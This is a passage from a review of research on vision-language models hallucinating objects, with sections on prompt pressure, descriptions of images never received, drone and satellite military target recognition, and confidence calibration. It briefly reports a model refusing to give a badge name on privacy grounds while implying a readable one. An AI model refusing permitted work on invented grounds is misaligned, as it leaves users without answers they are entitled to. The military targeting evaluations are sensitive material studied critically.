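*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) compared asking whether an object is present with presupposing that it is. For each of 3,000 everyday photographs from MSCOCO, software picked a visible object, an unrelated absent object, and an absent object that often appears with what is visible. For a baseball photograph, these were a bat, a statue and a baseball cap. The team asked a yes/no question about each, then a question that presupposed the cap: "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" The table shows how often five open models wrongly accepted the absent objects.

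| Model | Unrelated object, yes/no | Plausible object, yes/no | Plausible object, presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.9% | 35.1% | 58.4% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 14.4% | 38.8% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.1% | 13.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.8% | 18.5% | 35.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.9% | 45.4% | 93.7% |

Every model accepted the plausible object 1.7 to 3.1 times as often when the question presupposed it. Some of the labels are probably wrong, because a detector and a VLM decided which objects were absent. But both kinds of question concerned the same objects, so bad labels can't easily explain the gap. The scoring may explain part of it, because a language model judged whether each answer rejected the assumption, and it may have counted "the logo isn't legible" as an acceptance even though that answer invents no logo.

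The tripod is a harder case than the baseball cap because it looks like the object in the question. In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested such lookalikes on 258 photographs. For example, one photograph showed a newspaper but no magazine. They asked whether there was a newspaper and whether there was a magazine, then asked a question that assumed the magazine was there, such as where it was. As a control, they asked the same kind of assuming question about a randomly chosen absent object.

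| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Is the visible object there? | 97.4% |
| Is the absent lookalike there? | 77.8% |
| Where is the random absent object? | 72.8% |
| Where is the absent lookalike? | 43.5% |

These are averages over 15 runs. Ten models ran with reasoning switched off, and five of them ran again with it switched on. The models varied widely on the last question. With reasoning off, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus rejected the false assumption 74.8% of the time, and the small Gemma 3 4B did so 1.9% of the time.

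Turning on reasoning lowered average accuracy on the last question from 60.9% to 40.2% for the five models tested both ways, and Qwen3.5-Plus fell from 74.8% to 36.8%. When asked directly with reasoning on, Qwen3.5-Plus correctly answered that the lookalike object was absent on 78.3% of the photographs. So on at least 41% of the photographs, it answered that the object was absent but also accepted a question that presupposed it was there. Wang and colleagues think that written reasoning can turn weak visual cues into apparent support for the absent object. A model asked which shoulder the rifle is on could similarly treat a dark tube beside the man's neck as evidence of a rifle.

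Some of these errors may come from reading the question charitably. A person asked where "the magazine" is might point to the newspaper, assuming the questioner used the wrong word. That is harmless at home, but if an analyst asks which shoulder the rifle is on and the model answers "his right shoulder", the analyst will probably take the answer as confirmation that there is a rifle.

### Pressure to answer

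A prompt can also press the model for an answer. In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated 600 images in which the requested detail was missing or unreadable, such as the name on a badge or the time on a clock. They gave three small open models five prompts for each image. For a badge, the first prompt asked whether the name was clearly visible, and the second asked the model to "please attempt" to transcribe it. The prompts then grew more forceful, and the fifth demanded the name "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

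Human annotators counted the answers that contained invented details. All three models gave far more of these answers at the second level than at the first, but the rate later fell at the third level for Qwen3-VL-8B, at the fourth for Qwen2-VL-7B and at the fifth for MiniCPM-V 2.6. Hong and colleagues suggest that aggressive wording can trigger the refusals that developers train into models for hostile requests.

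Pressure alone doesn't explain the jump between the first two levels, because the first prompt asks whether there is a readable name and the second presupposes one. Moving from "Is he holding a weapon?" to "What weapon is he holding?" makes the same change. A refusal at the fifth level doesn't mean that the model used the image better. In one published example, the model declined to reveal the name on a badge because doing so might compromise someone's privacy. That answer doesn't invent a name, but it implies that the badge has a readable one.

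*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to nine open models and 800 images. The new images included scenes that suggest an absent object, such as a speaker at a podium without a microphone. From the first level to the fifth, DeepSeek-VL-7B's hallucination rate rose from 38.6% to 63.8%, while InternVL2.5-8B's stayed between 14.1% and 14.6%. Gemma 4 E4B's rate peaked at 13.5% at the third level and fell to 0.1% at the fifth. A developer therefore can't assume from testing one forceful prompt that milder ones are safer.

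For the absent objects, the two strongest prompts changed the rule for answering as well as the tone. The fourth included the instruction, "When uncertain, err on the side of PRESENT." The fifth required the model to mark the object present unless it was completely certain that the image contained none. A model that answered "present" may simply have been following these instructions, but the team scored the answer as a hallucination.

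In a surveillance system, an instruction to "report any possible weapon" would also lower the amount of evidence needed for a "yes". That can be sensible for a first search, but anyone who later reads "weapon present" needs to know that less evidence was required. The model's stated confidence may not reveal this. In the podium example, the answer changed from "absent" to "present" and back over the five prompts, but the stated confidence was 95 every time.

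### Denials that a cautious prompt produced

Naming weapons in a prompt can also cause the opposite error. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke, November 2026) describes a system that flags violent clips for a security operator. Qwen3-VL-8B described the clips four seconds at a time, and a second model read the descriptions along with other evidence. The first prompt for the descriptions included a careful-sounding instruction: "Mention weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries only if you see them."

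The model ended 91% of its descriptions by denying that any of the listed items were visible, sometimes just after describing a gun. It had apparently treated the list as items to report on whether or not they were present. These denials led the software to record 11,188 contradictions between sources, such as a denial of weapons alongside the sound of a gunshot.

Mokhtari and colleagues replaced the instruction with "Describe only what you see; do not list things that are absent." The share of descriptions containing a negation fell to 6%, and only 16 contradictions remained. They call the new prompt neutral, but it also forbids mentioning absent things, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that ban from the effect of removing the mention of weapons from the prompt.

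Such a denial could hide a real weapon. It could also cause a false alarm if a program searched the reports for the word "weapons" and ignored the "no".

The team had similar trouble with a language model that labelled speech. When its definition of a threat included giving orders, it flagged 715 lines of dialogue, many of them ordinary commands. Limiting the definition to threats of violence cut the number to 129. A system that labels people "hostile" could depend just as heavily on a definition the analyst never reads.

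### Descriptions of images that the model never received

The question "What weapon is the man in this picture holding?" assumes that there is a picture and that the man in it is holding a weapon. In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested how models respond when there is no picture. They introduced the term "mirage" for the confident descriptions that models often give in this case. An analyst can check an ordinary object hallucination against the image, but with a mirage there is no image to check.

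The Phantom-0 test has 200 questions in 20 categories, from X-rays to satellite views, including "What is the license plate number shown?" The team sent only the text of the questions to models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time.

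The invented details were often precise. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Comparing the two answers would have exposed the error, but two models might well agree on "rifle" if the question made it the obvious answer.

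These rates may be somewhat too high. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and they counted every other answer as a mirage. A reply that gave only general advice about reading X-rays, without describing an image, could therefore have been counted as a mirage.

Most models produced mirages far more often, 90% to 100% of the time, when the prompt included the common instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." The instruction is meant to keep answers close to the image, but it also implies that there is one. The note "Number of attachments: 1" had a similar effect, even in the companies' consumer apps, where models otherwise noticed a missing image more often than they did through the programming interfaces that developers use. Military software would probably also send questions through such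 an interface, with the same standard instructions each time.

Models can also score well on visual benchmarks without the images. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when given only the text. On MMMU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 76.0% of the questions correctly with images and 47.9% without, so it kept 63% of its score. Random choice among four options would give 25%, so some of the retained accuracy is luck. The rest could come from general knowledge, clues in the wording, or questions that appeared in the training data.

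To show how well a model can score from such clues alone, the team trained a small language model on questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the images. It beat the leading VLMs on unseen questions from the same benchmark and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on a vehicle-recognition test would likewise be weak evidence that a model can recognize vehicles if the questions gave away the answers.

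The team also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects and better in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works differently when it answers as though an image were present, and so picks up clues that it doesn't use when guessing. The comparison covers one model, and the new prompt also asked for a written reason, which could have affected the answers. Whatever the cause, a test that tells the model to guess may understate how many questions it can answer without the image.

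### Why invented scans tend to show disease

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a description and a final diagnosis of five types of medical image, including skin photographs and chest X-rays. They told the model that one image was attached, but attached none, and ran each request 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single answers, but overall the model named a disease much more often. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

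Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train VLMs. Training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the correct words, and this penalty is called the loss. The best model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best model that uses them, by the amount

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

where the right-hand side is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known.

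Suppose the question "What weapon is the soldier holding?" accompanies a set of training pictures, 95% of them showing a rifle and 5% a pistol. A model that ignores the pictures and always gives "rifle" a probability of 95% has an average loss of 0.29 bits, while a model that reads the pictures perfectly has a loss of zero. If the two weapons were equally common, the lowest average loss possible without using the pictures would be one bit. So the more predictable the answer is, the less training pushes the model to use the image. Since none of these pictures shows empty hands or a blank frame, the training doesn't teach the model what to answer in those cases.

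Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that a model without a picture answers as if it had the kind of picture that usually goes with the question. People tend to collect and publish scans that show something noteworthy, so that picture would often show disease. This fits the results, but the team assumed this step without demonstrating it. The request for a "final diagnosis" may also have made Gemini more likely to name a disease.

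No one has tested whether VLMs have a similar bias towards threats. They might, by the same argument, because published pictures of war often show tanks, explosions and armed men. A model trained mainly on routine surveillance might instead describe an empty road, which could be just as dangerous for a patrol. Researchers could repeat the medical experiment with a missing drone image, asking for a plain description in some runs and for "any threats" in others. That would help separate a bias in the model from one in the question.

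### When a video feed fails

A drone can lose its data link, its camera can return a black frame, or a program can resend an old picture. If the software still submits the analyst's question, the model may describe an armed man without having received a current image of the place. Asadi and colleagues warn of the same failure in hospitals, where an upload can fail or an automated workflow can drop an image. Barkley and colleagues' "Commander" worked only from written reports, so it could not have noticed if one of them had been written without an image.

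Ordinary software can catch the simplest failures by checking that a file arrived and that its pixels aren't all black. A frozen feed is harder to catch because it shows a real but outdated image of the right place. Outdated images are already a problem in targeting. For example, the imagery in use before the Minab strike was seven years old.

Ahmed and colleagues tested ten open models with blank images, wrong images of the right kind, and images from an unrelated field. Before any extra training, the models produced mirages for 45% to 88% of these inputs. After the team trained them to decline such questions, the rate fell to 3% to 18%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones involved wrong images of the right kind. Yesterday's picture of the same road would be a wrong image of the right kind, so checking its time stamp would be a better safeguard than relying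 on the model to reject it.

The training also made models decline to answer questions about some valid images. Across four training runs of the same model, the share of valid images declined ranged from 3.5% to 25%. At 25%, an analyst would get no answer for one valid image in four and might go back to the untrained model.

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, left the VLM unchanged and added a separate check before releasing its answer. The check uses CLIP to measure how well the image fits the question. Without it, 14 VLMs had mirage rates of 57% to 75%. The best versions of the check reduced the rates to about 6% or 7%. But an old picture of a road fits a question about that road, so this check might also fail to catch a frozen feed.

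### What Mirage Probes found inside the models

A model could also receive the right picture and still answer as though it had none. The answer alone wouldn't reveal this. In *Mirage Probes* (June 2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues therefore looked for signs of it in the activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. Their main results are for two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

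The team ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given without the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. They also reworded each question in four ways, keeping the image and the meaning the same, and found cases in both models where the label changed. A slight change of wording can therefore change whether a model asks for a missing image or answers as if it had one.

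They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the activations recorded with the image present. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On questions about radiology images, a probe of one part of the network was right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen. A classifier that used only the words of the answers was right 62% of the time for Ovis and 59% for Qwen, so the activations contained some information about mirage-like answers that the wording did not. On the other two benchmarks, the Qwen probe reached only about 57%.

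Another set of probes, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 96% to 97% accuracy on the radiology questions. This is less surprising than it looks, because the labels also came from comparing answers with and without the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that two processes produce mirages. In the first, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the second, it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers from that. They suspect the second process in radiology, where the questions gave few clues to the answer but mirage-like answers were still common. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not alter the model's activations to see whether the answers changed.

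The labels are also uncertain, because a model that correctly reads a normal X-ray would count as mirage-like if it would have given the same answer without the image. The probes may partly detect whether the image agrees with that default answer. If there are two processes, replacing "What weapon is he holding?" with "What is he holding?" should help most when the answer comes from the text. It might do little when the model already wrongly represents the image as showing an armed man.

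## Tests on weapons and military vehicles

Police body-worn cameras often film scenes in which a false report of a weapon could get someone hurt. In a November study, *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested how often AI systems report events that such footage does not support. They used 27 public recordings, totalling 118 minutes, from 16 UK police forces. Each system listed the events in a recording with their start and end times. A language model, GPT-5, then sorted the events into 16 types, such as a confrontation with someone holding a knife, the use of a Taser, or a handcuffing. Another model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, received the video and sound and judged whether the recording supported each event.

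| System | Reported events without support | F1 for finding events |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own pipeline | 13.6% | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 52.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 49.7 |

Even with the best system, about one reported event in seven lacked adequate support in the recording. The judge rejected events that were duplicated, uncertain or only partly right, as well as invented ones. Two people checked 100 of the reports and rejected 25, of which 15 were plainly unsupported and 10 were partly supported or uncertain. The judge agreed with them on 96 of the 100. It accepted only one of the 25 they rejected, but with so few cases, its true rate of such mistakes could be close to one in five.

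The recordings over-represent severe incidents that made the news. Weapons and fights are rarer on an ordinary patrol, so a larger share of the reports of them could be false.

Mustafa and Husain give no error rates by type of event, so we can't tell how often the systems invented a weapon. Eight of the recordings contain a confrontation with someone holding a knife, hammer or similar object, and two contain a firearms incident, but the unsupported reports could be mostly about handcuffs or mostly about knives. An event also counted as supported if it was audible, so an officer shouting about a knife might support a report of one that the camera never showed. However, removing the audio component from the best pipeline only raised its unsupported rate from 13.6% to 13.9%.

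The "weapons" in the paper's title are mainly knives that police have already seized. An officer photographs a knife, and a system called KnifeHunter ranks the most similar products in a catalogue of 543 kinds. Every test photograph shows a knife, so the results don't show whether the system would match a comb or a phone to a knife in the catalogue. UK police forces use KnifeHunter, but its accuracy in the field is unknown.

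### False tank alarms in a video game

The public test closest to drone targeting is a February 2026 study by Barkley and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They recorded 55 ten-second clips in the video game Battlefield 6, from the viewpoint of a small drone. Twenty clips showed destroyed tanks or infantry fighting vehicles, 20 showed working ones, and 15 showed trucks, excavators and light armoured vehicles that the detector Grounding DINO had mistaken for tanks. From each clip, the team gave a VLM the frame with the detector's highest confidence score. They tested four small open VLMs with 4 to 12 billion parameters, which they compressed to run on a laptop.

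For the 15 false alarms, the prompt stated that a detector had identified a military tank and asked the model to confirm or deny this. Both versions of Qwen3-VL correctly answered "deny" every time. Gemma3-12B was right on 14 (93.3%) and Gemma3-4B on 12 (80%). In some of its errors, Gemma3-4B mistook construction machines for military armour.

This is a good result for the Qwen models, especially since the prompt suggested the wrong answer. But "deny" was correct for all 15 clips, so a program that rejected everything would also have scored 100%. Barkley and colleagues did not ask the models the same question about real tanks, so the test can't show how many genuine targets the check would reject. Fifteen clips is also a very small sample, and a model that gets them all right could still have a true error rate of up to about 18% at the 95% confidence level.

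Most of these false alarms also involved objects, such as military trucks, that are not tanks but may still be lawful targets. The excavators are better evidence of whether a VLM could protect civilians, but they made up only part of the 15.

### Damage that was not there

Barkley and colleagues then asked whether each of the 40 tanks and infantry fighting vehicles was operational or destroyed. The prompt defined both words and explained that a dirty vehicle could still be operational.

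| Model | Wrecks recognised as destroyed | Working vehicles recognised as working |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemma3-4B | 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Gemma3-12B | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Gemma3-12B correctly classified only 40% of the working vehicles, often reporting catastrophic damage to intact ones. Its perfect score on wrecks is less impressive because it answered "destroyed" for 32 of the 40 vehicles. Gemma3-4B gave that answer for 33 and was right less than half the time.

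The Gemma models made 33 errors, and in 29 of them they reported a working vehicle as destroyed, which mainly endangers the attacker's own soldiers. The Qwen models made only three errors in total, but in all three they reported a wreck as a working vehicle, which could draw an attack onto people nearby.

The models also had to tell main battle tanks from infantry fighting vehicles, which carry troops and have lighter armour and a smaller turret. On 20 working vehicles, accuracy ranged from 55% for Gemma3-4B to 90% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Gemma3-12B recognised all ten infantry fighting vehicles but misclassified six of the ten tanks as infantry fighting vehicles.

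### Replacing the images with accurate text

A model may attack the wrong vehicle because it misread the picture, or because it read the picture correctly and chose badly. Barkley and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with the Scout and Commander experiment, in which the Commander chooses a target using only the Scout's written reports. Each of the five scenarios had a working tank, a truck and a destroyed tank, and the working tank was the right choice.

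In the first version, each model wrote its own reports. In the second, all the Commanders received the same reports from Qwen3-VL-8B, which had described the vehicles accurately.

| Model as Commander | Right choice with its own reports | Right choice with accurate reports |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

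Gemma3-12B's success rate rose from 20% to 100% when it worked from correct descriptions of the pictures instead of its own, so its main weakness was in describing them. In one scenario, it had reported a working T-64 tank as destroyed. As Commander, it then read three reports of destroyed vehicles and sent the drone to the wrong objective. The damage test supports this conclusion, because the model had reported 12 of 20 working vehicles as destroyed.

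The experiment provides less evidence about tactical reasoning. The Commander's prompt listed an operational tank as the greatest threat and trucks and wrecks as less important, so with accurate reports the model only had to find the words "operational tank" and follow the instruction. The working tank also seems to have been objective A in every scenario, so a model that always picked the first option would have scored 100%.

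Barkley and colleagues attribute the failure to Gemma3-12B's image encoder, but replacing the pictures with text can't establish that, because it removes the whole process of turning a picture into a description, including any influence of the language prior. The encoder may have missed the intact turret, or the language model may have written "destroyed" because battlefield scenes made that word likely.

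Gemma3-4B never chose the working tank when given accurate reports. In one case, its response identified a fully operational T-72 at objective A, but it sent the drone to objective B because of an "overturned M1A2 Abrams" that none of the reports mentioned. The model was working from text, so a better camera would not have prevented the error.

### Photographs at long range and in bad weather

In a 2025 study of target recognition, Ranasinghe and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One of their image sets contains 2,595 photographs of eight kinds of military vehicle, taken from 1,000 to 5,000 metres away. Each model had to name the vehicle inside a box that a detector had drawn. When given a list of labels and told to describe the vehicle's features first, GPT-4o correctly named 73.6% of the vehicles at 1,000 metres, 73.5% at 2,000 metres and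 only 36.4% at 3,000 to 5,000 metres. Accuracy fell similarly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The scoring may have been generous for questions without a list of labels. The models often used names for vehicles that differed from the official ones, so the team looked for the word each model used most often for each type of vehicle. If that word counted as correct, a model that consistently called a personnel carrier a tank could have scored well.

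When the team added simulated rain to 200 computer-generated desert scenes, all 13 models lost between 2.96 and 3.03 percentage points on the question without labels, whether they had started at 64% or 11%. Models this different would normally lose different amounts, so the exact figures may be unreliable. The large drop at long range is more believable, because a distant vehicle covers very few pixels.

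In individual answers, an explanation can help or mislead. A model first called an armoured personnel carrier in a thermal image a tank, then corrected itself after describing the vehicle's features. But with the same method, the model called a tank in heavy simulated rain a "boat", citing a "curved hull" and "surrounding water". The wrong name is a misclassification, and the model also added false details to support it. An analyst might find the answer more persuasive with those details than the word "boat" alone.

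In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested how well CLIP classified 289 small images of vehicles, cut from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. CLIP only picks a label, so all its errors here are misclassifications. It was right on 81% of the images from the first video, 45% from the second, which was of poor quality, and 88% from the third. A buyer who saw only the third video's results would have expected errors on about one image in eight, but the same system could misclassify more than half.

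The September study mainly tested whether a VLM could explain such failures. Software grouped similar images, and GPT-5 mini received ten images from each group and listed five things they had in common. The group on which CLIP did worst, with 44% correct, came almost entirely from the poor-quality video. GPT-5 mini listed silhouette, colour, angle, background and lighting, but not image quality. In a trial with dog photographs that the team deliberately blurred or partly blacked out, the model noticed the blur but also described the group as "indoor", which did not consistently fit the pictures. The prompt required five descriptions, so the model may have added this one to complete the list.

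### Missile sites from above

Köksal and Alatan (2025), in *MilChat*, tested models on satellite images of real military sites and civilian places. They collected 318 images of surface-to-air missile sites, which a military imagery expert checked, and compared them with images from in and around cities. They asked each model to explain the image in detail and counted the answer as a military report if it contained "military", "missile" or "silo". The test set had 203 military images and 100 civilian ones.

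| Model | Military images reported as military | Civilian images reported as military |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0 of 100 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27.6% | 0 of 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.3% | 1 of 100 |
| MilChat-R1 | 80.8% | 2 of 100 |

The general models almost never reported a military site where there was none, but they missed most of the real ones. The first column understates their performance on typical sites, because another model, Qwen2-VL-72B, had already failed to recognise 188 of the 203 military images. The second column probably overstates their performance near a battlefield. Most places in and around cities look nothing like a missile site, but Köksal and Alatan found that even MilChat-R1, the small model they had trained for the task, could mistake industrial buildings and circular fields for military sites.

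The wording of the question strongly affected the results. Qwen2-VL-72B identified 101 of the 318 military images when asked to explain the image, and 245 when asked "Is this a military area?" This comparison covers only military images, for which "yes" was always right. Without the same question about the civilian images, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from recognising missile sites and how much from answering "yes" more often.

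Vision-language models make many more errors when asked ordinary questions about overhead images. In *Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI judges found unsupported statements in 47% to 61% of the answers from eight models. Qwen3-VL-4B did worst, although it had rejected all 15 false tank alarms in the Carnegie Mellon test.

### When a VLM removes false targets and when it adds them

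These results support two readings. Barkley and colleagues argue that a VLM makes a detector safer by rejecting its mistakes. Ranasinghe and colleagues argue the same but give only one example and no rate. The opposing reading is that the VLM adds new errors, such as invented damage and unsupported events, and presents them in sentences that look more authoritative than a detector's box and score.

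Suppose a detector raises 100 tank alarms, for 40 working tanks, 40 wrecks and 20 trucks and excavators. A VLM first rejects whatever it classifies as not a tank, then whatever it classifies as destroyed. Assume that the models err at the rates in the Carnegie Mellon tests and that any truck accepted as a tank also passes the second step. Assume too that neither model rejects a real tank at the first step, which the study did not measure.

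| After the check | Working tanks kept | False targets kept |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 40 | 60 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40 | 4 |
| Gemma3-12B | 16 | About 1 |

Both models remove nearly all of the false targets. Gemma3-12B would seem the better choice to a buyer who counted only the false targets that remained, but it removes so many partly because it reports damage that does not exist on 24 working tanks. Qwen3-VL-8B keeps every working tank on the target list but also leaves four wrecks on it.

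The VLM's role matters as much as its accuracy. A model that can only confirm or reject a detector's alarms may discard a real target or confirm a false one, but it cannot add a target where the detector found nothing. A model that writes free descriptions can add a second vehicle, a weapon or an event that no detector reported. At least some of the unsupported events in the policing study were additions of this kind.

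The evidence is therefore fairly encouraging for a narrow task, such as asking a well-tested model whether an excavator is a tank. It gives much weaker support for letting a VLM describe a scene and then choosing a target from its description. The Qwen models succeeded at this in all five game scenarios, but Gemma3-12B failed in four.

### What public evidence leaves out

The Carnegie Mellon clips come from a game, which probably draws its wrecks from a limited set of designs. Real wrecks vary more, and interference, compression and glare degrade real drone video, so models could do worse on real footage than on these clips. They could also do better, since a model trained mostly on photographs might misread a game's dirt and smoke. Only a test on real footage could show which effect is larger.

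Realistic footage is hard to obtain, so researchers often degrade clear images instead. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP by covering parts of images of 18 types of military vehicle and adding artificial rain and snow. This let them control how much of a vehicle was hidden, but a black bar doesn't look much like a hedge or a camouflage net. Alblas and colleagues had more realistic images, but their war footage came from three videos, and a second set, recorded in conditions meant to resemble operations, came from only two sites.

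Larger collections have other weaknesses. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) uses 2,778 test images from MSTAR, a well-known set of radar images. They cover 11 types of object, including the T-72 tank, a bulldozer and a simple geometric shape. For each type, the training and test images show the same individual object from angles only two degrees apart, so a high score would be weak evidence that a model could recognise a different T-72. Every image also contains one of the objects, so the score would provide no evidence on whether the model reports objects that are not there.

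The choice of models also limits these studies. Barkley and colleagues chose small models because a drone has little room for computing hardware, and Ranasinghe and colleagues tested large ones that are now several generations old. The best models of late 2026 may do much better on the same images. Analysts at a headquarters could use them, but a drone that has lost its data link would still depend on a model small enough to run on board.

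The least is known about systems in military use. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, September 2026) describes an assistant for image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force that runs without an internet connection and accepts reconnaissance pictures. On a ten-question test about a manual for identifying radars and antennas, the assistant scored 8 out of 10, the same as the average of four analysts, and took 7 minutes compared with their 26. But the questions were about electromagnetic waves and antennas, and did not require the assistant to identify a target in an image. The analysts also wrote a report on a target picture, but without the assistant's help.

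None of these studies measures how often a VLM reports a weapon in the hands of an unarmed person. The vehicle tests do not cover this, the policing study does not separate weapons from other events, and the satellite images are too coarse to show what anyone is carrying. A useful test would use real drone footage of people holding rifles, tripods, spades or nothing, and would report the false-positive rate for each group without a weapon. Until someone runs that test, any estimate of how often a VLM would mistake the man's tripod for a weapon has to rely on tests of tanks and everyday objects.

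## Whether confidence scores, decoding methods and second checks catch the error

A confidence score could help an analyst decide how far to trust a model's report that "the man is carrying a rifle", but the score has to be calibrated, so that reports scored at 80%, for example, are right about 80% of the time. A developer could also try to prevent a false report by changing the decoding method, which is how the model chooses its words, or have another system or a person check the answer.

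### Calibration in numbers

Suppose a model reports a rifle 200 times. It gives 100 of the reports a confidence of 90%, and 60 of those are right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 60%, and 55 are right. The gaps are 30 points and 5 points. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual summary, averages the gaps and weights each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big| = 0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 17.5\%$$

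A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't help an analyst tell which answers to doubt. For example, a model that is right 73% of the time and attaches "73%" to every answer has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

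Calibration can also fail when a system is used somewhere new. In the earlier base-rate example, a confidence of 97% on every alarm would be well calibrated where half the people are armed, but far too high where only 50 in 10,000 are.

### Wording, stated confidence and token probability

As earlier examples showed, fluent wording is a poor guide to confidence. An analyst can instead ask the model to state how confident it is, or software can read the probabilities the model computed for its tokens. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared these two measures for seven models on multiple-choice questions about images. The table shows results for two of the models on MMBench, a general test, and on the harder MMStar.

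| Model and test | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMBench | 4.4% | 37.6% | 90.4% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMStar | 12.3% | 29.3% | 68.3% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o, MMBench | 7.6% | 6.0% | 91.3% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 28.4% | 21.7% | 74.0% | 59.0% |

Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence in all four rows, even though GPT-4o's stated confidence was closer to its real accuracy. Qwen's stated confidence was slightly worse than guessing at separating them. This may partly be an artefact of the team entering a confidence of 50 whenever a model gave none. On the academic test MMMU-Pro, Qwen's stated confidence did better than its token probability, so neither measure is reliably better.

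Dang and colleagues then combined the two numbers with a measure of their agreement, using questions with known answers to set the weights. GPT-4o's ECE on MMStar fell to 7.7%, but its AUROC also fell, from 74.0% to 72.9%. The combined number was closer to the model's average accuracy but no better for identifying wrong answers.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on what it has just written. Qwen3-VL-4B and a version of it trained to give better-calibrated confidence answered mathematical questions with images. When the researchers replaced a model's description of the image with a different one, confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases for the ordinary model and in 82% to 90% for the trained one. The models still had the image, so they could reasonably have relied on it rather than the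 new description.

The team also measured confidence just before and just after the models wrote remarks such as "wait" or "let me recheck". Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the ordinary model and 49.0% for the trained one, and it did not consistently fall. In one example, the ordinary model interrupted itself six times, reached a wrong answer and gave its confidence as 9 out of 10.

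A larger version of the trained model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 8.1%. Yang and colleagues point out that a model could get a low ECE by learning how often it is right on easy and hard questions, without checking the answer it has just given. An analyst needs to know whether the model's answer about a particular man on a particular road is right. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reviewed 1,000 of the trained model's answers and found that visual hallucination was the main cause of its confident errors.

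Token probabilities can also fail to reveal errors. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B compressed to save memory, as a model aboard a drone might be. On 2,000 questions about everyday photographs, its confidence stayed near 99.9%, but it answered 55.6% correctly. Dang and colleagues had found the same model's probabilities quite informative on MMBench, but they compared the probabilities of the answer options, while Erol averaged over all the tokens in each answer.

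Averaging can hide the one doubtful word. Suppose "The man is carrying a rifle" has six tokens, and the model gave "rifle" a probability of 48% and each of the others 99%. Erol's measure, the geometric mean, is then

$$(0.48 \times 0.99^5)^{1/6} = 0.88$$

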